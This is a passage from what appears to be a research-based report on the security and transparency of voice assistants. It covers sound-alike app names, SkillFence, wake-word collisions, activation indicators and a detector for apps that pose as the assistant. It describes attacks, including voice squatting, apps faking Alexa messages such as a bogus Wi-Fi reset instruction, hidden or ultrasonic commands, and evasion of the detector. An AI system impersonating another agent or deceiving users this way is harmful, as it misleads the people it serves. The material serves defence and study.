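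The next step is to choose a threshold distance below which the software treats two names as confusable. A higher threshold catches more real confusion but also rejects more harmless names. Zhang and colleagues measured the distance between the correct name and the mistaken one when agents misheard names in their experiments. The distance was 1.8 for synthetic voices and 3.4 for human voices. But they set the scanner's thresholds at 0 and 1, so it would have missed many similar mistakes.

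Phonetic distance only predicts confusion, so someone still has to use recordings to test the names that look risky. The speakers should vary in accent, age and sex, because two names that sound distinct in one voice may sound alike in another. If 300 recordings produce no confusion, a tester can be 95% confident that the error rate is below 1%. At an error rate of 1%, a household that called an agent 20 times a day would still reach the wrong one about every five days.

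### Why the number of names matters

A check has to compare every name with every other. With *n* names, each one pairs with *n* − 1 others, but this counts every pair twice, so the number of pairs is:

n(n − 1) ÷ 2

| Names | Pairs to compare |
|---|---|
| 3 | 3 |
| 10 | 45 |
| 1,001 (Google's voice apps in November 2017) | 500,500 |
| 19,670 (third-party Alexa apps in the same month) | About 193 million |

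Alexa had about 20 times as many apps as Google Assistant but nearly 390 times as many pairs of names to compare. A computer can calculate the distance between every pair, but people can't review all the close matches. If one pair in 10,000 needed a human decision, a set of ten names would almost never require one, while the Alexa store would require more than 19,000.

Once a store's list has no sound-alikes, the store only has to compare each new name with the names already on it. That takes nine comparisons for the 10th name and 19,669 for the 19,670th. It is harder to find a new name that sounds different enough from all the others.

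### What the scanner found in the stores

Zhang and colleagues ran their scanner on both stores. It also checked for names that added common words to another app's name, using 11 openings, such as "my", and six endings, such as "please", from the team's survey of users.

| Alexa apps with at least one confusable rival | Same pronunciation (threshold 0) | Slightly different pronunciation allowed (threshold 1) |
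|---|---|---|
| All matches, including identical names | 3,718 (19%) | 4,718 (24%) |
| Without identically spelled names | 531 (2.7%) | 2,630 (13%) |
| Matches involving added words | 345 (1.8%) | 938 (4.8%) |

*The paper's text gives the first figure as 3,655.*

Most of the apps in the first column had exactly the same name as another app, which a ban on duplicate names would have prevented without any analysis of pronunciation. Google's store was much smaller and banned duplicates, and the scanner found only four apps there with similar-sounding names at the higher threshold.

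Allowing a difference of about one sound raised the number of suspicious apps from 531 to 2,630, so the count depends heavily on the threshold. Many of these apps were probably harmless, since the scanner measures resemblance, not the developer's intentions.

Developers' intentions can be hard to judge. For example, apps about scuba diving and football had the invocation name "space geek", which 18 apps about the universe also used. Zhang and colleagues suspected that the developers were imitating popular apps. The developers may instead have copied a sample app and forgotten to change its name. A reviewer could reject the name either way, since it has nothing to do with scuba diving or football.

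The scanner recognised only the added words on its list, so it would miss a squatter whose name used some other common phrase.

### SkillFence

*SkillFence* (Hooda, Wallace and colleagues, 2022) shows why a store can't solve the problem by refusing every name that might be confused with another. It measured the phonetic distance between Alexa apps' names, using weights similar to those of Zhang and colleagues but adjusting for name length, so the two scales are not comparable. The team then picked names that were unusually close to another app's name and asked Alexa for each one, in synthetic speech and in clips of human speech.

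Alexa opened the wrong app in 30 of 106 tests with synthetic speech and 13 of 48 with human speech, but never when the distance between the names was above 400. About 5% of all pairs of names in the Alexa store were closer than that, so in a store of 51,964 apps, each name would have around 2,600 others that close on average. A store that refused any name within 400 of an existing one would therefore have to refuse almost every new app.

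The tests with human speech may also have missed some confusion. Hooda and colleagues tested each name with three people's speech and counted the majority result. If Alexa misunderstood only one of the three, they would have recorded no mistake, even though people who speak like that person might regularly reach the wrong app.

SkillFence, their browser extension, avoids the large number of neighbours by considering only the apps that a particular person is likely to want. It works in four steps:

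1. It looks at the user's browsing history and installed Android apps. Someone who often visits Fitbit's website, for example, probably wants the real Fitbit app on Alexa.
2. It finds the matching Alexa app by checking for a link to that app on the company's own website. A squatter can copy a company's name and description but can't easily add a link to its website.
3. It enables that app in the user's Alexa account.
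4. It disables all apps with similar-sounding names.

The last two steps work because Alexa favoured enabled apps. In tests with the intended app enabled and its rivals disabled, Alexa never opened the wrong app, though it sometimes opened nothing.

SkillFence thus combines a collision check with authentication, and adds evidence of what the user wants. This evidence helps when two names sound identical, because better speech recognition could not separate them. Amazon's reviewers ran into this problem when Hooda and colleagues submitted a test app called "Phitbit". The reviewers first reported that the app did not work, because their spoken request had opened Fitbit. They approved it after another submission, but the researchers never published it.

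### What SkillFence would do for a household

Hooda and colleagues evaluated SkillFence with data from 116 Alexa users. It secured 90.83% of the apps that people needed and wrongly disabled the other 9.17% (the false rejection rate). It also left 19.83% of the potential squatters enabled (the false acceptance rate).

At these rates, SkillFence would disable about one app by mistake in a household that uses ten voice apps, and someone would have to notice and turn it back on. It would also miss about two in every ten sound-alike apps that it should disable.

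The household's chance of reaching an impostor each time it used an app would be below 20%, for two reasons. The researchers counted every unused app with a close enough name as a squatter, and most of those were presumably honest. Also, an app that stays enabled does nothing until Alexa opens it by mistake. When the researchers asked for the apps the 116 people used, Alexa opened the wrong one 23 times without SkillFence and six times with it. On average, the share of requests that opened the wrong app fell from 6.2% to 1.8%.

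The protection is also uneven. SkillFence missed squatters mainly when it could not identify the app a person used, either because the company's website had no link to it or because the person's history had no trace of the company. In those cases it would not disable any of that app's sound-alikes. A household would therefore have good protection for most of its apps and none for a few, and might not know which were which.

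The 90.83% figure probably overstates how well SkillFence would work automatically. Of the 162 apps that participants used, 72 were missing from its records because the companies' websites did not link to them, and the researchers added those by hand. Among 3,659 Alexa apps that connect to users' accounts on other services, they found such links for only 474. Amazon could fix this easily by requiring every developer to include a link.

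Setting up SkillFence took about an hour on average, mostly because it had to disable apps one at a time and pause to avoid Amazon's robot detection. Amazon could do this much faster on its own servers. Some people will not want to give an extension access to their browsing history for the sake of a smart speaker, even though SkillFence processes it on the user's computer. The tests predate Alexa+, which may choose between services differently.

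### Accents, languages and chosen names

Phonetic distance depends on a standard pronunciation that many people don't use. Two words that differ in one accent can sound identical in another. Kumar and colleagues found Alexa errors that were systematic in only one American region, and a check based on a single dictionary would miss some of those. A register could store several pronunciations of each name, but every addition would create more possible collisions and rule out more names.

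Checking for sound-alikes is harder across languages. A wake word may be distinctive in English but resemble an everyday phrase in German, as "Amazon" does. Speakers of different languages may also pronounce the same brand differently. Speech Technology gives Huawei and Baidu as examples of names that English speakers may find difficult. A global register would have to decide which speakers' pronunciations to use when comparing names.

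Companies also need to test a wake word against everyday speech, which no register contains.

A register could cover fixed wake words such as "Alexa" and "Hey Google" in advance, but not those that users choose themselves, such as the name of the family dog. Amazon advises keeping wake words distinct, including alternatives that customers choose, but it does not specify how different they must be or how to test them. The company also wants every agent to have a "unique" wake word, but a unique spelling is not enough, because names such as Coles and Kohl's sound alike.

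### When two businesses have a right to the same name

More than one business can have a legitimate claim to the same name. Speech Technology's examples include Bob's Meat Market and Bob's Auto Service, which customers might both call "Bob's". Trademark law often lets businesses share a name if they work in different trades or countries. If a global register gave each name to only one holder, the others with a legitimate claim could not register it.

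Hooda and colleagues counted 8,978 Alexa apps that shared an invocation name with at least one other app. If Amazon banned duplicates, it would have to decide which apps to rename, and customers would have to learn the new names.

A strict uniqueness rule can also encourage squatting. Hooda and colleagues report that outside developers on Google's platform claimed names close to those of companies such as Lyft and Papa John's, which prevented the companies from using them. A squatter could try to sell the name to its rightful owner. A register could reserve names for trademark holders, but this would disadvantage small businesses without a registered trademark.

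Whoever ran the register would have to settle such disputes. A large technology company would have the data to do this, but might favour its own agents. An independent body such as GS1 would be more neutral, but Amazon, Apple and Google would have to agree to follow its decisions. The projects based on the DNS avoid much of this argument by relying on domains that companies already own. This works because coles.com.au and kohls.com are spelled differently, but the names "Coles" and "Kohl's" sound the same when spoken.

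### Attacks that use the correct name

The Burger King advertisement used Google's real wake word, so a collision check would have found nothing wrong. It would also miss an ultrasonic command or an instruction hidden in a song, if either contained the right wake word. Hooda and colleagues say that SkillFence does not address such attacks.

Authentication doesn't help here either. It can prove to the user's device that it has reached the real Google Assistant, but it doesn't establish who gave the command, which is what's unknown in these attacks. It also doesn't show whether a registered app will later misbehave. For example, a voice app that pretends to close may have a distinctive name and a verified owner.

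### Checking only the agents on one device

A phone with three agents has only three pairs of wake words to compare, so a check on the device could be much more thorough than a global one. It could also avoid some disputes. For example, Coles and Kohl's could both keep their names as long as nobody installed both agents on the same device.

| | Global register | Check on one device |
|---|---|---|
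| Names to compare | Thousands or more | Usually fewer than ten |
| Languages and accents | Those of all users | Those of the household |
| Wake words chosen by the user | Missing | Included |
| Disputes over ownership | Someone has to settle them | Matter only if both agents are installed |
| Names of voice apps in a company's catalogue | Could be included | Mostly out of reach |

The device could also test its real wake-word detectors instead of relying on phonetic distance. It would play recordings of agent A's wake word to agent B's detector, and the other way round, since B's detector may respond to A's wake word even if A's detector ignores B's. Three agents would need six such tests, and ten would need 90. Agent makers could supply recordings from many speakers, and the device could run the tests whenever somebody installed an agent or changed a wake word.

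Samsung asks owners for a voice sample when they set up Perplexity's wake word, so a phone could also test that sample on the other agents' detectors. This might reveal that the detectors seriously confuse wake words spoken in the owner's accent, but a few samples can't show that a wake word is safe. Even if five samples caused no mistakes, the true error rate could still be as high as 45%. The check would still need the larger set of samples from the agents' makers.

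A check on the device would do little to prevent confusion between invocation names, because the catalogue of voice apps is stored on a company's servers and can change daily. The company that runs the store is better placed to compare these names, and could apply stricter thresholds to apps that handle money or personal accounts.

If two wake words on a phone clashed, one agent would have to change its wake word. The simplest rule would be to change the wake word of the agent installed later, but Gemini comes with most Android phones, so this would usually affect its rivals. In the EU, that would be hard to reconcile with Google's duty to let people activate rival agents much as they activate Gemini. The phone could instead show its owner the clash and let them choose which agent keeps its wake word.

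## Can people tell which agent is listening?

People often can't tell which agent is listening, even when a device has only one. Major, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *Alexa, Who Am I Speaking To?*, surveyed 237 people and found that they often mistook other companies' voice apps for Alexa. Several agents on one device give people more to keep track of, and nobody seems to have published a test of how well people can tell them apart.

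Activation transparency covers the lights, sounds, screen signs and logs that show people which agent is listening and what it recorded. People may want to know whether the microphone is on, whether an agent is awake, which agent it is, and where the recording went. A cue that shows one of these may not show the others. For example, a speaker waiting for its wake word has its microphone on but no agent awake.

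| Cue | Is the microphone on? | Is an agent awake? | Which agent is it? | Where did the recording go? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light | Yes | Yes | Only if each agent has its own colour or pattern | No |
| Tone | Only at the moment it changes | When the agent starts or stops | Only if each agent has its own tone | No |
| Voice | Only with a spoken notice | Once the agent replies | Only if the voices differ and nobody copies them | Only with a spoken notice |
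| Screen sign | Yes | Yes | Yes, with a name or logo | Yes, if it names the company |
| Log | Afterwards | Afterwards | Afterwards | Afterwards |

### What Amazon's guide recommends

Amazon's design guide for the Voice Interoperability Initiative covers all four. Amazon asks every agent on a shared device to show at least three attention states:

- listening, when someone has called the agent by voice or touch and it is recording
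- thinking, when the agent or device is processing the request or waiting for a reply from a server
- speaking, when the agent is delivering its answer

Agents may use their own lights and sounds for these states, but the meanings should not conflict. In Amazon's example, a colour that means "listening" for one agent should not mean "microphone off" for another.

That rule applies within one device, and colours already conflict between devices. According to *Front panel*, a page in a Denon speaker manual, a red light means the microphone is off. According to Apple's *About the orange and green indicators in your iPhone status bar*, an orange dot means an app is using the microphone, and a green dot means an app is using the camera, with or without the microphone. On Android, the microphone indicator is a green dot.

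The three attention states don't identify the agent. Amazon wants customers to "always know what agent they are talking to", and suggests distinguishing agents by colours, logos, sounds and even personality. A device with one agent needs five signals: one for each attention state, one for waiting and one for "microphone off". If every agent had its own signal for each state, users of a device with *n* agents would have to learn 3*n* + 2 signals, or 11 for three agents. It would be easier to learn three colours for the agents and three light patterns for the states, plus the two shared signals, for a total of eight.

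Amazon also strongly recommends that the microphone's on/off button have no other function. Otherwise people would have to remember, for example, whether a short or long press silences the device.

All of this advice comes from a company that makes such devices. When Rubenson announced the guide in 2020, a video showed the recommendations on a prototype. The prototype shows that engineers can build the cues, but finding out whether people notice and understand them would require tests with ordinary users.

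### What people notice and believe

Zhang and colleagues, who studied confusable app names, asked 156 owners of smart speakers how they usually knew that a conversation had ended.

| Main sign that the conversation was over | Amazon Echo owners (105) | Google Home owners (51) |
|---|---|---|
| The agent stopped talking | 52% | 45% |
| The agent said "Goodbye" or something similar | 23% | 37% |
| The light went off | 25% | 18% |

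In the survey, 78% of respondents relied mainly on speech or silence, which a dishonest app can fake. The light is probably harder to fake, because the device controls it. But Zhang and colleagues point out that people may not be looking at the device, or their view may be blocked. The survey covered habits, so it doesn't show how many people would notice the light if it stayed on.

An Echo's light also doesn't show which app is running, and Major and colleagues point out that other companies' apps can sound just like Alexa's own functions. The researchers told participants that other companies make some of Alexa's apps, then played short clips and asked which were genuine Alexa functions or messages. Participants had particular trouble with three of the clips.

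| Clip | Correct answers, all 237 participants | Correct answers, 41 frequent users |
|---|---|---|
| Baseball scores from another company's app | 33.3% | 22.0% |
| An app posing as Alexa's parental controls | 3.0% | 4.9% |
| A fake message about a lost Wi-Fi connection | 11.4% | 7.3% |

The fake Wi-Fi message told listeners to hold down a button, which would have reset the device. One participant believed it and explained, "It sounds official?" Another claimed to have "heard this one before", although the researchers had invented it. Experience with Alexa did not protect people, though the study included only 41 frequent users.

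Participants judged clips online, so they couldn't check the Alexa phone app as they might at home. The study also had no comparison with a device that names the running app. The study shows that people need a better cue, but not which cue would work.

Giving each agent a different voice or tone would help only if other agents and apps could not copy it. Zhang and colleagues fooled participants with a recording of Google Assistant's announcement, so the device itself should identify the agent, through a light or part of the screen that no agent can control.

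People also have to understand a cue and act on it. Zhang, Vardhan and colleagues (2023) studied this with security indicators for Alexa apps, such as requests for permission to use personal data. (This is Yangyong Zhang, not Nan or Guoming Zhang.) The project's website, *Understanding Alexa Skill Security Indicators*, describes a survey and interactive interviews with 41 Alexa users. Many respondents understood what sharing familiar kinds of data meant for their security, but the researchers also found a permission request whose descriptions made two different permissions hard to tell apart. Amazon made changes after the researchers contacted the company.

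Designers have to make an indicator clear without making it annoying. *Are my Apps Peeking?* (Hassib, Abdelmoteleb and Khamis, 2020) tested ways of showing 15 people that a phone app was using the front camera. A frame around the screen annoyed and interrupted them least, but they understood it less well than a notification or a view of the camera's image. A small microphone dot is even less obtrusive than a frame, so it may also be less annoying but harder to understand.

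Devices without a screen can use spoken notices. Das and colleagues (2026) interviewed 21 users of voice assistants about notices for sharing voice data, then tested designs with 160 people. The notice's voice and timing most influenced which design people preferred. However, preference is only indirect evidence that people understand a notice, and the most pleasant notice may be easy to ignore.

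A mute button is the most direct way to tell whether the microphone is listening, but few people use one regularly. *Listen Only When Spoken To* (2020) reports that users find repeatedly muting and unmuting a speaker cumbersome. A muted speaker can't hear its wake word, so people have to walk over and unmute it before they can use it by voice, which defeats much of its purpose.

### People who can't see or hear the cue

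The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) brings together the EU's privacy regulators. Its *Guidelines 02/2021 on virtual voice assistants* (2021) explain how the EU's main privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), applies to voice agents. They recommend that people always be able to tell whether the device is only listening for its wake word and, especially, whether it is sending audio to a company's servers.

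The guidelines also call for both a visual and an acoustic signal at every change of state, partly because people often use voice agents without looking at them. A blind person, or someone in the next room, can't see a light but may hear a tone. Deaf people have to rely on the light, so a deaf person in the next room would need an alert on a phone or watch, perhaps with vibration.

Colour alone also can't show everyone which agent is listening. The iPhone has a setting that changes the orange dot to a square for people who can't rely on colour. On a device with three agents, a colour-blind person would need a different shape or a written name for each agent, and a blind person would need to hear the name.

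Neither Major and colleagues nor Zhang and colleagues report separate results for blind or deaf participants. The case for giving both kinds of signal is strong even without such results, but tests would help designers choose the signals. For example, a short tone may be hard to hear over a screen reader.

The EDPB's guidance also covers people who never chose to use the agent, including guests and "accidental users", who wake it without knowing. Someone who doesn't know that the owner has changed the wake word may say the new one in ordinary conversation. Companies should inform these people too, no later than when they process the recording, although the EDPB acknowledges that this could be especially difficult. An accidental activation is very unlikely to count as valid consent, so a company that discovers one should delete the recording unless it has another legal basis for keeping it.

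The EDPB's guidelines interpret the GDPR and are not a separate law. The final version, adopted in July 2021, replaced the March 2021 draft, which the EDPB marks as obsolete. The European Commission's July 2026 decision on Android is mainly about competition. According to Nibeaudeau, it still allows Google to show privacy indicators, but that is weaker than a requirement to name the agent. People can revoke the right agent's access only if they know which one was listening.

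### The green dot that never goes out

Nibeaudeau's own project shows that an accurate indicator can be almost useless. Home Assistant's Android app listens for its wake word through ordinary microphone access, so Android shows the green dot whenever wake-word detection is on. The dot correctly shows that an app has microphone access, but it looks the same before and after the agent wakes.

If someone makes 20 requests a day and each takes 15 seconds, the agent records requests for five minutes a day, or about 0.35% of the time. If the dot appeared only during requests, anyone who saw it would know that the agent was recording one. But if the dot is on all day, a person who glances at it at a random moment has about a 0.35% chance of seeing it during a request, which is the same estimate they would have made without looking.

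A microphone dot that is always lit shows only that wake-word detection is on, which the owner already knows. The dot would presumably look the same if a second app started using the microphone, so the owner could miss it.

Nibeaudeau considers the indicator dot "the right design" and blames Android's restrictions for the problem. With an isolated wake-word check, the dot can stay off while the phone waits and appear when audio reaches the assistant, so it is informative again.

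Isolation and the dot could also make up for each other's weaknesses. A dishonest developer could write a check that accepts almost any sound, and isolation would not prevent this. But the phone would show the dot each time the check let audio through, so an owner might notice the dot during ordinary conversation.

Owners can't see isolation working, so they have to trust the operating system instead of the app. The dot also no longer shows whether the microphone is on, since the phone keeps listening for wake words while the dot is off. The EDPB wants people to be able to find out about this listening too, and a settings page that lists every agent with an active wake word could show them without a permanent light. Once several agents can listen at once, the phone would also need to show the agent's name beside the dot.

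### Finding a recording afterwards

A person who missed the light may still be able to find the recording. In its guide, Amazon recommends that every agent let customers see which recordings it handled and delete any voice history it keeps. Amazon also recommends that customers know when agents share data with each other and have the chance to consent.

Separate histories are least helpful when a request goes to the wrong agent. If someone calls agent B but agent A's detector responds, the recording will be in A's history, where they have no reason to look if they think B responded. With three agents, they may have to search three histories in three different apps. Deleting B's history would leave A's recording in place. Similarly, the EDPB says of voice apps that when several companies process the same data, a request to one of them does not automatically apply to the others.

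Many people don't manage the history of even one voice assistant. Carnegie Mellon University's *Smart speakers & privacy choices* cites 2019 research in which 26.8% of users did not know they could delete their device's history, and only 11% had done so.

The device could keep a single log of its own, in which the arbitrator records the time, the wake word, the agent it chose and how long the audio stream lasted. The log would not need to store any sound. It would be for owners, unlike Android's existing log, which is for security researchers. It would need protection because it would reveal when people were at home and talking to an agent.

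A device log can show that the phone sent eight seconds of audio to a company, but not whether the company kept the recording or passed it on. To find that out, the owner has to rely on the company's own records.

### Detecting an app that poses as the agent

In voice masquerading, an app poses as another app or as the agent, which makes spoken cues misleading. Zhang and colleagues built a detector that would let the company running the agent warn the user.

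Part of the detector checks what the app is about to say. It compares the app's response with a list of phrases that normally come only from the agent, such as an announcement that another app is opening. A neural network turns each sentence into a list of numbers, or vector, that represents its meaning. The detector then measures how closely the vectors for two sentences, *a* and *b*, align:

similarity = |*a* · *b*| ÷ (length of *a* × length of *b*)

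A score of 1 means the vectors align perfectly, and 0 means they have nothing in common. Responses from legitimate apps scored no more than 0.79 against the agent's phrases. Reworded versions of those phrases scored at least 0.83 against the originals, so the researchers set the threshold at 0.8. The gap is narrow, and they acknowledge that a larger set of conversations might lead to a better threshold.

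The detector also checks whether the user is trying to leave the app, which can be hard to judge. When someone using a sleep-sounds app says "play thunderstorm sounds", they may want a sound from that app or a different app called Thunderstorm Sounds. A classifier compares the request with known system commands and with the running app's description and previous response. If it classifies the request as an attempt to leave, the agent can remind the user which app they are talking to, or close that app.

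| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| 2,200 labelled requests, half of them attempts to leave the app | Caught 95.16% of the attempts; 96.48% of alarms were correct |
| 25 staged attacks | Caught all 25 |
| 9,582 real requests to the team's public test apps | 341 alarms, of which 326 (95.60%) were correct |

The share of correct alarms was only slightly lower for the real requests than in the first test, even though attempts to leave were much rarer, which often makes alarms less reliable. Some of the 326 correct alarms were set off by people asking for the weather or trying to switch off the television, which is presumably why the correct alarms far outnumbered the 52 attempts to open another app that the team counted in the same data.

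Those 326 cases were moments when a dishonest app could have deceived someone, not known attacks. The researchers could not calculate how many such moments the detector missed. The only attacks in the tests were 25 that the team wrote. The detector caught all of them, but it could still miss up to about 11% of similar attacks, at 95% confidence. The researchers also warn that attackers who knew how the detector worked might evade it.

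The detector would be harder to use on a device with several agents. Zhang and colleagues designed it for a company that checks other developers' apps. If agent A imitated agent B, A's company would have little reason to report it, so the device's manufacturer would have to run the check. Agents based on language models also word their replies more freely, which probably makes a list of typical phrases less useful.

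### Why a warning may come too late

A light or tone does not block a command, so it helps only if somebody is there to notice it, realises something is wrong and reacts in time. Suppose, using invented figures, that somebody is near the device during half of all unwanted activations. They notice the cue 60% of the time, recognise half of the activations they notice as unwanted, and stop half of those before any harm occurs. The cue would then prevent harm in 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 7.5% of cases. Even if people nearby always noticed the cue, the figure would rise only to 12.5%.

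People are more likely to be able to intervene in time when the harm builds up slowly. The longest mistaken activations in Dubois and colleagues' study would have given someone time to press the mute button and keep the rest of a conversation private, but a command to unlock a door may take effect before anyone looks at the light.

An attacker can also choose when to act. An agent's spoken reply might alert the owner to an ultrasonic attack, but not if the attacker waits until the house is empty. A log would help the owner find out which agent had acted and revoke its access, but only afterwards. If the device required the owner's tap before unlocking the door, the door would stay locked even if nobody noticed the warning.
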